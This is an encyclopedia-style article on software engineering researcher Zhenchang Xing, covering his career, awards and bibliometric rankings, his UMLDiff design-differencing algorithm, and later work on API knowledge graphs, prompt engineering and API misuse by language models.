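# Zhenchang Xing: career and research in software engineering and responsible AI

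## Career, collaborators and honours

Zhenchang Xing is a software engineering researcher at Data61, the digital research arm of Australia's national science agency CSIRO, and an honorary associate professor at the Australian National University (ANU). He first became known for UMLDiff, an algorithm for finding design changes between two versions of an object-oriented program. He published it in 2005 with his doctoral supervisor, Eleni Stroulia. Much of his later work is about giving programmers the knowledge they need about software libraries. Since 2022 he has also worked on responsible AI, which for his group means developing AI systems that meet stated ethical principles such as fairness, privacy and accountability.

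Much of this work is in mining software repositories, a field whose researchers analyse stored code versions, bug reports and developers' discussions to learn how people build software. Many of the papers concern application programming interfaces (APIs), the sets of classes and functions through which one program uses another. Xing and his colleagues often store what they mine in a knowledge graph, a database of entities and the named relations between them. An entry might record, for example, that a program must open a file before reading it. Their later papers turn to large language models, neural networks that learn from large amounts of text or code to predict what comes next. Some of the newest deal with agents, systems in which such a model plans and takes actions towards a goal, often by using other software.

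### Posts

Xing received a bachelor's degree in computer software in 1997 and a master's degree in 2000 or 2001, both from Nankai University in Tianjin, China. His fellow profile at the Technical University of Munich's Institute for Advanced Study gives 2000 for the master's degree, while his Australian National University profile gives 2001. One may be the year he finished and the other the year he received the degree, but that is a guess.

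He then received a PhD from the University of Alberta in Canada in 2008. In *Supporting Object-Oriented Evolutionary Development by Design Evolution Analysis*, Xing (2008) thanks Stroulia for supervising what he describes as five years of work on how a program's design changes between versions and how developers can use that history. The university gave him a prize for research achievement in 2007 and another for his thesis in 2009.

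From 2009 to 2012 he held a Lee Kuan Yew postdoctoral research fellowship at the National University of Singapore. TUM's account of his career omits these years and starts in October 2012, when he became an assistant professor at Nanyang Technological University, also in Singapore. He moved to the ANU as a senior lecturer in October 2016 and became an associate professor in January 2020. In March 2022 he joined Data61 as a senior principal research scientist. CSIRO also names him as science leader of its SE4AI (software engineering for AI) team. He had already led a project on software engineering for AI systems at the ANU, starting in April 2019.

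He was still at Data61 in July 2026. FSE 2026, a software engineering conference held in Montreal from 5 to 9 July, lists him under that affiliation, with three papers and a seat on the programme committee.

Xing's official CSIRO and ANU biographies are undated, so they need to be read with care. The ANU biography advertises PhD scholarships for the 2018 intake and gives his publication count as over 80. His entry in dblp, an online bibliography of computer science, lists 81 journal and conference items up to the end of 2017. That part of the ANU biography therefore probably dates from about 2018, although someone has since updated his rank and added awards up to 2021. CSIRO's figure of over 180 peer-reviewed papers fits 2023, since dblp lists 173 items by the end of 2022 and 203 a year later.

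The two biographies therefore describe his students at different times. Around 2018, six had finished their doctorates. Two of them held faculty posts, two were postdoctoral fellows, one had joined Microsoft Research Asia, and one had joined Tencent's AI lab. By about 2023, more than ten had finished, and CSIRO describes eight of them as established or rising academics. His team then had eight PhD students and seven postdocs and research scientists.

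### Collaborators

Xing has written very little alone. The dblp bibliography lists sixteen items under his name from 2003 to 2008, and thirteen of them are by Xing and Stroulia only, in that order. After he left Alberta, they published together once more, in a five-author chapter from 2011 that compares two methods of finding differences between software models.

In Singapore he found new collaborators almost at once. He first published with Jun Sun and Yang Liu in 2010, on a tool for comparing formal specifications, mathematically exact descriptions of what a system should do. A bigger change came in 2011, when he began publishing with Xin Peng of Fudan University in Shanghai, who co-wrote 15 of his 23 publications from 2011 to 2014. Several of these are about code clones, stretches of code that programmers have copied and perhaps altered. Others are about feature location, which means finding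 the part of a program that carries out a given function. Peng, Sun and Liu all co-wrote both of Xing's 2014 papers.

Xin Xia began publishing with Xing in 2015. According to MSR 2026, a conference on mining software repositories, Xia is now at Zhejiang University and previously directed a software engineering laboratory at Huawei. David Lo of Singapore Management University, who had written one paper with Xing in 2011, began working with him again at the same time as Xia. Xia and Lo were both co-authors on nine of Xing's twenty publications in 2018, including a large field study of how professionals read code. Chunyang Chen, who later became Xing's host in Munich, first published with him in 2016, when they co-authored six conference papers. Several of those papers use data mined from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. From 2018 Chen and Xing also worked on the graphical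 interfaces of mobile apps.

Xing began working with the Data61 group after his other collaborators, but before he moved there in March 2022. He was already publishing with Liming Zhu and Xiwei Xu in 2020. Zhu is a research director at Data61 and a professor at the University of New South Wales, according to FSE 2026's *Liming Zhu*. He directed Data61's Software and Computational Systems programme from 2015 to 2025, according to CSIRO's *Liming Zhu*. The conference programme printed with ASE 2021's *Call for Papers* lists a paper with Xing at the ANU, Xu and Zhu at Data61, Peng at Fudan and Xia at Huawei.

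Qinghua Lu, the first author of many of the group's responsible-AI papers, joined Xing's collaborators in 2022. In 2024, Lu and Xu each co-wrote 20 of his 28 journal and conference publications. Xing worked less often with his earlier collaborators, but Peng, Lo and Chen each published with him again in 2025.

### Honours

Xing's best-known award is for UMLDiff. The conference on Automated Software Engineering (ASE) gives a Most Influential Paper award to work from its past meetings, and ASE's *Most Influential Papers* lists UMLDiff as one of two winners in 2021. The committee then chose among papers about 14 to 16 years old, so this was close to the last year in which a 2005 paper could win. UMLDiff was the third paper from the 2005 meeting to receive the award. Xing and Stroulia gave the award talk together on 16 November 2021. TUM lists the award under 2005, the year of the paper.

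UMLDiff had also been nominated for a best-paper award when it was new. The ANU biography mentions a nomination at ASE 2005, where UMLDiff was his only paper.

The other main paper awards come from ACM SIGSOFT, the software engineering group of the Association for Computing Machinery; IEEE TCSE, the corresponding council of the engineers' association IEEE; and individual conferences. The table combines TUM's list of awards with dblp's author order. ICSE is the International Conference on Software Engineering, ICSM (later ICSME) is the conference on software maintenance, and CAIN is a newer conference on AI engineering.

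| Year | Award | Conference | Subject of the paper | Xing's place among the authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Best paper | ICSM | How developers of the Eclipse programming tool restructure code | First of two |
| 2011 | Best paper | ICSM | How developers search for a feature in code | Third of four |
| 2018 | ACM SIGSOFT distinguished paper | ASE | Machine-written descriptions of code changes | Fifth of six |
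| 2018 | IEEE TCSE distinguished paper | ICSME | A knowledge graph of warnings about APIs | Fourth of seven |
| 2019 | IEEE TCSE distinguished paper | ICSME | A knowledge graph of programming tasks | Second of six |
| 2020 | ACM SIGSOFT distinguished paper | ICSE | Text labels for unlabelled parts of app interfaces | Third of seven |
| 2021 | ACM SIGSOFT distinguished paper | ASE | Sending bug reports to the right component | Second of seven |
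| 2021 | Most Influential Paper | ASE | UMLDiff | First of two |
| 2022 | ACM SIGSOFT distinguished paper | CAIN | A roadmap for responsible AI | Fifth of five |
| 2024 | ACM SIGSOFT distinguished paper | ICSE | Explaining hard-to-read Python code | Second of six |

He is first author only on the two papers with Stroulia. Distinguished paper awards are also less exclusive than a single best-paper prize. ASE 2021 gave them to at least four papers.

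CSIRO credits him with three ACM SIGSOFT distinguished papers, while the table lists five. The higher number is more reliable because TUM names each paper and meeting, and the ASE 2021 programme separately marks the bug-report paper as a winner. The correct number was three at the end of 2021 and four by 2023. CSIRO's count of his publications fits 2023, so it most likely hadn't updated its award count. The ANU's list is also incomplete. It includes the Most Influential Paper award from ASE 2021 but omits the distinguished paper from the same meeting.

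That ANU list also includes some smaller prizes. Xing won an IBM Eclipse Innovation Award in 2004, when he was Stroulia's student, and a best paper award in 2016 at SANER, a conference on analysing and re-engineering software. He also received two awards for tool demonstrations (2016 and 2019), one for the best industry paper at a conference on software reliability (2018), and one for his reviewing (2019).

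In 2024 TUM's Institute for Advanced Study appointed Xing to a Hans Fischer Senior Fellowship, in a focus group on software engineering for AI. CSIRO remains his home institution. His host is Chen, who by then was a professor in Munich and had been his co-author for eight years.

### The fifth-place ranking

CSIRO also states that Xing ranked as the fifth most active senior software engineering researcher in the world. The claim comes from Wong, Mittas and colleagues (2021), *A bibliometric assessment of software engineering themes, scholars and institutions (2013–2020)*, the latest in a series of such rankings that the *Journal of Systems and Software* has published since 1994. They collected 11,668 papers from 25 journals and conferences and counted how many each researcher had written or co-written. To be fair to younger researchers, they split researchers into three bands by the date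 of their first peer-reviewed paper. The most senior band, "experienced", covers those who first published before 2004, and Xing falls just within it because his first paper is from 2003.

With 66 papers, Xing ranks fifth in the senior band. Ahmed Hassan leads it with 118, and Rocco Oliveto is just ahead of Xing with 68. CSIRO's ranking is therefore correct, but only among senior researchers. Across all three bands Xing would be ninth, because David Lo, Gabriele Bavota, Xin Xia and Yang Liu, all in the younger bands, each published more.

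"Active" here refers only to the number of papers. Wong and colleagues gave every author full credit for each paper, which favours people who work in large teams. Four of the eight researchers ahead of Xing in the combined order (Lo, Hassan, Xia and Liu) are his co-authors, and a paper he wrote with Lo and Xia adds one to all three researchers' totals.

He is not in the top twenty of the same study's two other rankings. One counts only journal papers. Of his 66 papers, 16 were in journals and 50 at conferences, while the experienced researchers at the bottom of that top twenty had 23 journal papers each. The other ranks researchers by average citations per paper. Only 21 of the 101 researchers who led their bands in output were also among the most cited, so his absence there is common among prolific authors. Wong and colleagues advise caution with the citation figures because a paper that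 opens a new line of research may take years to be cited, and a passing reference counts as much as real use of a method.

His output has grown since the period they studied. By January 2026, dblp listed 78 journal items, 170 conference items and 116 preprints for him. Of the 248 journal and conference items, 90 were from 2022 or later. These totals overstate the number of separate works, because dblp lists many of the preprints again as published papers and gives some journal articles a second entry because they were also presented at a conference. The journal items also include a few editorials.

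## Comparing software designs across versions

Design differencing compares two versions of a program to find out how its structure has changed. An object-oriented program is built mainly from classes, which combine data (fields) with the procedures that work on that data (methods). Packages group related classes, and a class can inherit fields and methods from a more general class, its superclass. Developers often rearrange these parts, and much of that work is refactoring, which means restructuring code without changing what it does.

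Programmers usually compare versions with a text tool such as GNU diff, which lists added, deleted and changed lines. This is useful for merging two people's edits, but if a developer renames a class, the tool reports one deletion and one addition. In his thesis, Xing gives the example of two classes that print a customer's film rentals, one as plain text and one as a web page. Each class had its own copy of a method, `value`, until a developer moved the method into a new superclass that both classes share. The text comparison in Eclipse, a popular programming tool, showed one changed line, five new lines and a block of code replaced by a single line. UMLDiff reports that both copies of `value` moved to the superclass.

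Some design tools avoid the problem by giving every class and method a permanent identifier. That works only if the whole team makes every change in the same tool, which is rare.

The thesis has three research questions: how to accurately recognise the changes to a design from one version to the next, how to analyse those changes to understand why developers made them, and how to use the results to help people continue developing the program. UMLDiff is the answer to the first question, and the rest of the thesis depends on it.

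### How UMLDiff works

Xing and Stroulia (2005), in *UMLDiff*, described an algorithm that takes two versions of a Java program and returns a list of design changes. The name comes from the Unified Modeling Language (UML), a standard notation for software designs. The algorithm goes through these steps:

1. Extract a graph from each version. The nodes are packages, classes, interfaces (lists of methods that a class promises to provide), fields and methods. The edges are relations between them, such as which class contains a method, which methods call it and which fields it reads.
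2. Match items with the same name. The algorithm starts at the top of both graphs and pairs items of the same kind and name whose parents it has already paired. These pairs become landmarks for the later comparisons.
3. Find renamed items. Within each pair of matched parents, the algorithm compares the leftover items from the old version with those from the new one. It pairs an item with its most similar candidate if their similarity is above a threshold that the user sets.
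4. Find moved items. Here the algorithm compares leftover items that have the same name but different parents, again using a threshold.
5. Report everything still unpaired in the old version as removed, and everything still unpaired in the new version as added.

The algorithm finds all the matches, renames and moves at one level, such as classes, before it goes down to the next. Every renamed or moved pair also becomes a landmark. At the end, it checks the paired items for smaller changes, such as a new superclass or a different data type.

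All this depends on the assumptions that developers rarely delete an item and then add an unrelated one with the same name, and that a renamed or moved item keeps most of its relations. A renamed method, for example, usually still calls the same methods.

To compare names, Xing and Stroulia count the pairs of adjacent letters that two names share. The score is twice the number of shared pairs, divided by the total number of pairs in both names. Suppose that `VerticalDrawAction` is the new name and there are two candidates for the old one. `DrawVerticalAction` and `VerticalDrawAction` have 17 pairs each and share 15, so the score is 30/34, or 0.88. `AddVerticalAction` has 16 pairs and shares 12, so it scores 24/33, or 0.73. (These figures count repeated pairs, such as the TI that occurs in both "Vertical" and "Action".)

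A common alternative was to find the longest sequence of letters that both names contain in the same order, with gaps allowed. For both candidates that sequence is "VerticalAction", which has 14 letters. Twice that length, divided by the combined length of the two names, gives 28/36 (0.78) for `DrawVerticalAction` and 28/35 (0.80) for `AddVerticalAction`. The wrong candidate scores higher because it is shorter. Comparing letter pairs works better when a developer only changes the order of the words.

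The algorithm then compares relations. For each kind of relation, it measures how far the two items' related items overlap, using the landmarks to decide which of them are the same. It combines the results like this:

(name similarity + sum of relation similarities) / (name similarity + number of kinds of relation)

In his thesis, Xing gives the example of a method that a developer renamed from `statement` to `plainStatement`. He gives the names a similarity of 0.5. The parameters (a method's inputs) and callers match completely, so each scores 1. The new method relies on a new class to do its work, so the two methods have no direct calls in common, and UMLDiff follows the chain of calls further. It finds 23 items that both methods end up using and six that only the new one uses, which gives 23/29, or 0.79. The overall score is (0.5 + 1 + 0.79 + 1) / (0.5 + 3), or 0.94. The only other candidate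 in that class, `getRentals`, scores 0.14.

Relations can therefore identify a renamed method even when the names are no help. In one test, UMLDiff correctly paired `getDataArea` with `calculateAxisSpace`.

### The test on JFreeChart

Xing and Stroulia tested the algorithm on JFreeChart, an open-source Java library for drawing charts. They compared 31 successive releases from December 2000 to November 2004, some with more than 800 classes, and set both thresholds to 30%. They then checked the reported changes by hand against the source code, its comments and the release notes to measure precision, the share of reported changes that were correct.

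| Type of change | Reported | Correct | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renamed package | 29 | 29 | 100% |
| Renamed class or interface | 128 | 121 | 94.5% |
| Moved class or interface | 306 | 306 | 100% |
| Renamed field or method | 2,024 | 1,927 | 95.2% |
| Moved field or method | 721 | 630 | 87.3% |
| Data type or return type | 710 | 677 | 95.4% |
| Visibility to other code | 855 | 845 | 98.8% |
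| Other modifiers | 303 | 299 | 98.7% |
| Superclass | 185 | 180 | 97.3% |
| Interfaces | 1,025 | 970 | 94.6% |
| Total | 6,286 | 5,984 | 95.2% |

The 2005 paper misprints the total of correct changes as 5,894. The rows add up to 5,984, which is also the total in the thesis and the only one that gives 95.2%.

UMLDiff performed worst on moved fields and methods. To find a renamed method, it only has to compare methods within one class, but a moved method could have gone to any class in the program. Most of the incorrect renamings it reported involved short methods that only read or set a field. These methods have few relations, so the algorithm has little to compare. It also mismatched some test classes and demonstration programs that had similar structures.

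The table leaves out the 17,018 additions and 5,802 removals that UMLDiff reported. Some of these must be wrong, because whenever the algorithm misses a renaming, it reports a false removal and a false addition.

Recall, the share of real changes that the algorithm finds, was harder to measure because nobody had a full list of what had changed. Xing and Stroulia made one by running UMLDiff again with the renaming threshold at 1%, so it would accept almost any candidate. It reported 2,945 renamings, and they judged 2,154 of them correct. UMLDiff had found 2,077 of these at the normal threshold, a recall of 96.4%. A similar run for moves produced 964 correct ones, of which UMLDiff had found 936 at the normal threshold, a recall of 97.1%.

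This method makes recall look better than it is. A renaming that UMLDiff misses even at 1% never gets onto the list, so it isn't counted as a miss. For the thesis, Xing added missed cases by hand, and recall for renamings fell slightly to 95.3%. Recall for moves rose to 97.8% because the total fell from 964 to 957, which is unexpected given that he had added cases to the list. That figure is also hard to reconcile with another table in the thesis, which gives a recall of 89.7% for moved fields and 88.3% for moved methods, even when the optional checks that find the most moves are switched on.

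The algorithm also can't detect an item that developers have both moved and renamed. It looks for renamed items only within the same parent and for moved items only under the same name, since comparing every leftover item with every other would take too long. When JFreeChart's developers moved the class `CrosshairInfo` to another package and renamed it `CrosshairState`, UMLDiff reported a removal and an addition.

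Xing and Stroulia found that UMLDiff made fewer errors when the versions it compared were closer together in time. Comparing two releases from early 2004, it got 15 of 159 renamings wrong. Six of these errors involved a group of related fields and methods, and five of the six disappeared when Xing and Stroulia compared weekly snapshots instead. The choice of threshold mattered less. At a threshold of 35%, overall precision rose to about 96%, while recall for renamings and moves fell to about 95%.

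The evaluation's main weakness is that all these figures come from one program, and the algorithm's designers also judged which of its answers were correct. The results are good evidence that UMLDiff worked on JFreeChart, but it is much less certain how well it would do on a program with messier names or less frequent releases.

### Class histories and the Eclipse study

Because UMLDiff can match a class before and after it is renamed, it can trace the history of that class. JFreeChart's `CategoryPlot`, for example, was called `BarPlot` until version 0.8.0. A text comparison would show two separate classes, but Xing has a single record of 21 versions, with the number of members that developers added, removed, moved or altered in each. He sorts these versions into five types, from "steady-state" to "intense evolution", and looks for classes that tend to change together. This analysis is part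 of his answer to the second research question.

Xing and Stroulia also wrote database queries that identify refactorings by combining several small changes into a larger one. For example, if a new class appears, existing classes start to inherit from it, and some of their fields or methods move into it, then a developer has probably extracted a superclass.

In 2006 they published a study of Eclipse based on these queries. They compared three pairs of major releases from 2002 to 2005, covering only the part of Eclipse for Java programming, which had about half of its classes. UMLDiff reported 58,973 changes. They set aside about 75% of these as features being added or removed. They attributed over 70% of the rest, or about 17% of all changes, to refactoring.

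The 17% is a rough estimate because deliberate refactoring couldn't be distinguished from changes that merely looked like it. Methods also counted as renamed if their parameter lists had changed, and 58% of the renamed methods had gained at least one parameter. Xing says that an extra parameter usually means new behaviour, so these cases shouldn't count as refactoring. It isn't clear whether the 70% excludes them.

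The comparison with Eclipse's refactoring commands is more reliable because it depends less on exact counts. The queries found 95 cases in which developers had split a new class off from an existing one, and 751 in which they had restricted access to part of the code. Eclipse had no command for either. Xing and Stroulia concluded that programming tools should support more of the refactoring that developers do by hand.

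### Diff-CatchUp

If a library's developers refactor its API by renaming a method, the library itself still works, but every program that calls the method by its old name breaks with the new version. Diff-CatchUp, which Xing and Stroulia published in 2007, helps programmers repair such programs.

The programmer selects an error that appears when they build their program with the new library. Diff-CatchUp identifies the changed part of the API and looks it up in UMLDiff's results. If UMLDiff has recorded a new name or location, the tool suggests it. If the item was removed, the tool finds code inside the library that used to rely on it and checks what that code uses now. It then ranks the possible replacements and shows examples of their use. This approach assumes that the library's developers have already had to solve the same problem in their own code.

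One of Xing's examples is `PlotFit.getFit`, a method that disappeared in JFreeChart 0.9.5. The only hint in the release notes was the mention of a new class, `MovingAverage`. Diff-CatchUp's top suggestion was a method of that class, and the tool also pointed to a demonstration program whose old and new versions showed how to make the switch.

To test the tool, Xing took the demonstration and test programs that came with one release of a library and built them with the next release. He counted a success if the tool's top ten suggestions included the change the library's developers had made and the tool also gave relevant examples. On JFreeChart it succeeded for 535 of 577 broken API items (92.7%). On HTMLUnit, a smaller library for testing web pages, it succeeded for 20 of 26 (76.9%).

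These rates are probably higher than an ordinary user would get. Xing had corrected UMLDiff's mistakes by hand before the test. He also looked for outside programs that had kept up with either library but found none, so he used the libraries' own demonstration and test programs. The database that Diff-CatchUp searched included the new versions of those programs. The tool could have found some answers in the repaired copy of the program it was meant to help repair, which a programmer outside the project would not have.

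Missing methods and constructors (the code that creates an object) were harder than most other problems, and the tool succeeded in 151 of 180 cases on JFreeChart. It fails when no code in the library has switched directly from the old item to its replacement, and some items have no replacement. Because the process starts from an error message, it gives no warning of changes that cause no error. For example, if a method's second number used to mean the end of a sequence and now means its length, the old program will still build but will probably give wrong results.

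### Later versions of the method

*Differencing logical UML models* (Xing and Stroulia, 2007), the journal version of the algorithm, appeared two years after the original and still relies on similar names and similar structure. The thesis keeps both but changes how UMLDiff uses them. It makes letter pairs one of three ways to compare names, though the choice makes little difference. On JFreeChart's renamings, letter pairs gave 86.0% precision and 97.3% recall, while the longest shared sequence gave 84.9% and 97.9%.

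A new rule about inheritance helped more, recovering about 7.6% of all method renamings. When a class replaces an inherited method with its own version, the two must have the same name, so if one has a new name, the other must have it too. UMLDiff can also compare the comments that programmers write beside their code. This raised recall for moved methods from 80.7% to 88.3% but lowered precision from 93.2% to 86.7%, so whether to use it depends on whether missed moves or false reports of moves are worse for the user.

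The Alberta group later compared two of its own algorithms in *Differencing UML models* (Mikhaiel, Tsantalis and colleagues, 2013), on which Xing was the last of five authors. Both algorithms treat a design as a tree in which packages contain classes and classes contain methods. One uses heuristics, as UMLDiff does, while the other applies a general method for comparing trees. The group ran both on several versions of an open-source program. They also proposed using design differencing to check whether a finished program matches its original design.

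## Giving programmers and language models knowledge of APIs

Diff-CatchUp helps programmers when an API changes, but programmers also misuse unchanged APIs, often because they don't know a rule for using them. Since about 2018, much of Xing's work has aimed to give such rules to programmers, and later to the language models that write code or operate software.

Java's `Iterator` is a simple example. Each call to its `next()` method returns another item from a list. If no items are left, `next()` throws a `NoSuchElementException` error, so a program should call `hasNext()` first and continue only if the result is true. Code that skips this check still works while items remain, which makes the mistake easy to miss.

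### Collecting the warnings

Researchers call rules like this API caveats. Xing was the fourth of seven authors on *Improving API Caveats Accessibility by Mining API Caveats Knowledge Graph* (2018), which began with a study of questions on Stack Overflow. The team found that caveats are often scattered across several documents and buried in long descriptions.

Their software uses sentence patterns to pick out ten kinds of caveat from Android's documentation. It then links each sentence to the class or method it concerns. If a sentence mentions only "this method", the software links it to the method whose description contains the sentence. The result is a knowledge graph that programmers can search by API.

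Forum posts also contain warnings, but in a messier form. *To Do or Not To Do* (2018) presents Disca, a tool that extracts advice on how not to use an API from question-and-answer discussions. It selects sentences that make sense on their own and groups them by their main terms to avoid repetition. Disca did better than four text-summarisation methods in the team's tests.

With a graph like this, a programmer who looks up `next()` can find the sentence about the exception. However, they have to suspect a problem before they look, and a program that checks code can make little use of an English sentence.

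### Detecting misuse in code

Ren, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *API-Misuse Detection Driven by Fine-Grained API-Constraint Knowledge Graph*, turned the sentences into rules that software can apply. Xing was the third of seven authors. For the iterator, their method works like this:

1. The software finds the condition for the exception in the documentation of `next()`, which is that the iteration has no more elements.
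2. It looks for a method whose description matches that condition. It scores each candidate on shared words and on similarity of meaning, and accepts the best match if the average score is above 0.8. Here the match is `hasNext()`.
3. It adds a constraint to the graph: `hasNext()` must be true before a program calls `next()`, or the program will get `NoSuchElementException`.
4. When a programmer's code calls `next()`, the detector looks for the check. If the check is missing, the detector reports the likely error, the method that would fix it and the original sentence from the documentation.

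The graph also records the order of calls and the permitted values of parameters. The team extracted 97,462 caveat sentences from the documentation of Java's standard library and derived 1,938 call-order constraints and 74,207 conditions to check. Two developers examined random samples and found that at least 85% of each type of information was correct.

Most earlier detectors learned common patterns from existing code and treated anything unusual as a mistake. Such a detector might learn that `next()` usually follows `hasNext()`, but not which call requires the other, so it could flag code that safely calls `hasNext()` without then calling `next()`. Pattern detectors also miss rules about APIs that few programs use.

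Ren and colleagues tested their detector on 239 known misuses in 54 Java projects. It reported 113 problems, 68 of which were known misuses, so its precision was 60% and its recall 28%. An earlier evaluation of pattern-based detectors had found at most about 11% precision and 21% recall.

The comparison isn't quite fair, because the team took those figures from the earlier evaluation and ran their own detector only on methods that contained a known misuse. Precision would probably be lower on a whole project, where most methods are correct. But they also counted all 45 unlisted reports as wrong, although some may have been real weaknesses. Recall was low mostly because the graph lacked the necessary knowledge, which was the case for 148 of the 171 missed misuses. For example, it didn't include the rule that a program may call an iterator's `remove()` only once after each `next()`.

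They also gave six buggy methods to 12 master's students, half of whom had the detector's warnings. The students with warnings fixed 94% of the bugs in an average of 2.7 minutes, compared with 75% in 5.3 minutes for the others. The biggest difference was on a call-order bug, which was fixed by all six students with warnings but only two without. The study was small, but it suggests that the warnings help most when the cause of a bug is hard to see.

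### A language model as the store of knowledge

The detector identifies APIs by their full names, such as `java.util.Iterator`. Code on forums usually uses only the short name, which can be ambiguous. `URL`, for example, may mean `java.net.URL` or a class in Google's web toolkit. Some snippets also use objects without declaring their types.

Existing tools looked up the missing names in a database of APIs and the code that typically surrounds them. To build the database, researchers had to compile many programs that used each library, and the tools failed when a name or its context was too unfamiliar. In *Prompt-tuned Code Language Model as a Neural Knowledge Base for Type Inference*, Huang, Yuan and colleagues (2022) used a language model instead. Xing was the third of six authors.

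They started with CodeBERT, a model that had learned to fill in missing pieces of code. They took source code from six libraries, wrote out the full API names and hid the parts that programmers usually omit. The model learned to restore them from up to five lines of code. For a snippet containing `Iterator`, the software adds blanks before the word, and the model should put `java.util.` in them. Because the length of the answer isn't known in advance, the software tries different numbers of blanks and keeps the answer with the highest average probability.

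Without this extra training, CodeBERT got 31% of names right. Training on a tenth of the library files raised this to 85%, and using four times as many files added only about five points. Hiding the whole missing part of a name during training mattered much more than the amount of data. When the team hid random pieces instead, as is common in training such models, accuracy reached only 36%.

The main comparison was with two lookup tools, SnR and COSTER, on 268 snippets from Stack Overflow. The team took both tools' results from the SnR paper.

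| Library | Huang and colleagues' model | SnR | COSTER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Android | 90.6% | 93.6% | 43.3% |
| GWT (Google's web toolkit) | 95.2% | 75.8% | 90.8% |
| Hibernate (databases) | 75.9% | 94.8% | 90.4% |
| Java's standard library | 98.9% | 71.1% | 56.2% |
| Joda Time (dates and times) | 97.5% | 89.5% | 57.1% |
| XStream (XML files) | 88.0% | 100% | 88.4% |
| Average | 91.0% | 87.5% | 71.0% |

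The model has the best average, but SnR beats it on three of the six libraries. Its clearest advantage is with names that weren't in its extra training. It got 71% of these right, compared with 98% of the names it had seen. A lookup tool can't return a name that isn't in its database. The model also did well on short snippets, with 89% accuracy on 120 examples of at most three lines.

The disadvantage is that the model always produces an answer, even without a good basis for one. It sometimes produced names that don't exist, and often chose `java.util.Date` when the right answer was the less common `java.sql.Date`. Programmers also can't trace its answers to a source, as they can with warnings from the constraint graph.

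About 24% of the errors involved a package that had been renamed from `javax.persistence` to `jakarta.persistence`. Huang and colleagues say these answers are correct because the model gave the newer name, but that name works only with the new version of the library. A database can record which version each name belongs to, but this model had no way to get the programmer's version.

### AI chains and Prompt Sapper

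By 2023, general-purpose language models could attempt many programming tasks from a prompt (a written instruction) without extra training. But long prompts for complicated tasks were unreliable, and it was hard to find which part had gone wrong. *Prompt Sapper* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proposed treating the writing of such prompts as software engineering. Xing was the fourth of its six authors.

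They built on the existing idea of an AI chain, which splits a task into steps. Each step, or "worker", has one job and uses either its own prompt or ordinary code. The chain can also contain conditions and loops. A chain for reviewing Java snippets might have one worker that fills in the full API names, a second that lists the checks each API needs, and a third that looks for those checks in the code. If the chain failed to flag a missing `hasNext()` call, its developer could test each worker separately to find the fault.

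Prompt Sapper is a tool for building these chains without writing code. A chatbot asks the user what they want, and the tool proposes a series of steps with three possible prompts for each. The user can edit the steps in this "design view" or assemble the chain from blocks on the screen. A companion paper, also called *Prompt Sapper* (2023), describes a larger goal of creating a marketplace for services that people build this way.

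Cheng and colleagues tested the tool on 18 people aged 18 to 25 who had learned Python. Ten had at most a year of programming experience. Each person built small question-answering programs and similar services in Python, with the full version of Prompt Sapper, and with a version that had no design view. The researchers varied the order and used three sets of tasks of similar difficulty.

Participants took an average of 1,689 seconds with the full tool and 2,366 seconds in Python, so the tool took 29% less time. The number of tasks they completed correctly didn't differ significantly. The version without the design view took 1,751 seconds, which wasn't significantly slower than the full tool. The time saved therefore seems to come from the blocks, with little or no help from the AI-generated steps.

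Screen recordings showed that people using Python spent much of their time looking for the right API call. Several were confused because OpenAI had renamed an input from `prompt` to `messages` between two of its models. Prompt Sapper hid the API, so its users didn't need to know these details. The timings fit this explanation, since nearly half of the total time saved came from the first and simplest task, a single call to a model.

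These results are from a 2023 study that used GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. A programmer in 2026 can ask a coding agent to write the same API call, so the time saved over Python would probably be much smaller.

### Can prompts work like APIs?

Xing is first author of *When Prompt Engineering Meets Software Engineering* (2025), which takes the comparison with software further. It introduces CNL-P, a controlled natural language for prompts, meaning a restricted form of ordinary language with fixed rules for grammar and meaning. The team also built an agent that converts ordinary prompts into CNL-P and a linter, a program that checks text for errors without running it. The team presents CNL-P as a set of natural and robust "APIs" for working with AI.

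The comparison works well for checking how a prompt is written. If a programmer misspells `hasNext()`, the Java compiler rejects the program before it runs, and a linter can similarly flag a prompt that breaks CNL-P's rules. This helps when several people maintain a long prompt, or when one worker in a chain depends on another's output.

CNL-P can make a prompt less ambiguous, but it can't guarantee what the model will do with it. A language model can misread or ignore a perfectly formed instruction, and its wrong answer may look just like a right one. By contrast, a call to `next()` with no items left always produces the same exception, so other code can rely on it. Cheng and colleagues had already noted in 2023 that nobody designs the behaviour of language models in detail, so developers have to test prompts by experiment.

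### API misuse by language models

Language models also misuse ordinary APIs. In *Identifying and Mitigating API Misuse in Large Language Models*, Zhuo, He and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens when models complete real code. They tested two small open models, StarCoder-7B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, and the 2024 version of the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. Xing was the fourth of seven authors.

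The team took 3,000 API calls in Python and 3,000 in Java from public code. They removed either the method name or its parameters and asked each model to fill the gap. This table gives the share of method names that exactly matched the original.

| Model | Python | Java |
|---|---|---|
| StarCoder-7B | 75.6% | 44.3% |
| GitHub Copilot | 63.7% | 53.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 85.4% | 61.2% |

A mismatched answer can still be correct, so two of the researchers examined a sample of the mismatches. (The paper gives the sample size as 6,701 in one place and 1,200 in another.) They judged 17% to 43% of the sampled answers acceptable, depending on the model and task. For Qwen, the best of the three models, this implies that about 10% of all its Python method names and 27% of all its Java method names were real misuses.

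The most common problem overall was hallucination, where the model invents a method or parameter. In one case a model wrote `setCubic`, which doesn't exist, instead of `checkIntervalContains`. Models also left out necessary items, added unnecessary ones, or used real methods that did the wrong thing.

The test covers only part of the range of API misuse. It can't measure how often models forget a check like `hasNext()`, because the researchers removed only one name or set of parameters at a time, so any earlier check was already in the human programmer's code. They also left out outdated APIs, which are hard to identify from a short snippet.

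The team built Dr.Fix to repair the errors. Much like an AI chain, it prompts a model to detect a misuse, classify it, explain it and then correct it. On a set that included 170 misused Java methods, GPT-4o produced 96 exact repairs with Dr.Fix and 52 with a simpler prompt. GPT-4o still produced 92 when Dr.Fix left out the definitions and examples of each misuse type, so most of the improvement came from dividing the work into steps.

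All these models are old or small by the standards of late 2026, so their error rates shouldn't be applied to current models. Coding agents can also run what they write, which quickly exposes an invented method. A missing `hasNext()` call is harder to catch this way because the program fails only if a test runs out of items.

### Gecko

An agent that books flights or moves files uses APIs directly, and a mistake may have consequences before anyone can correct it. In *Gecko*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built a simulator where an agent can practise its API calls first. Xing was the third of six authors.

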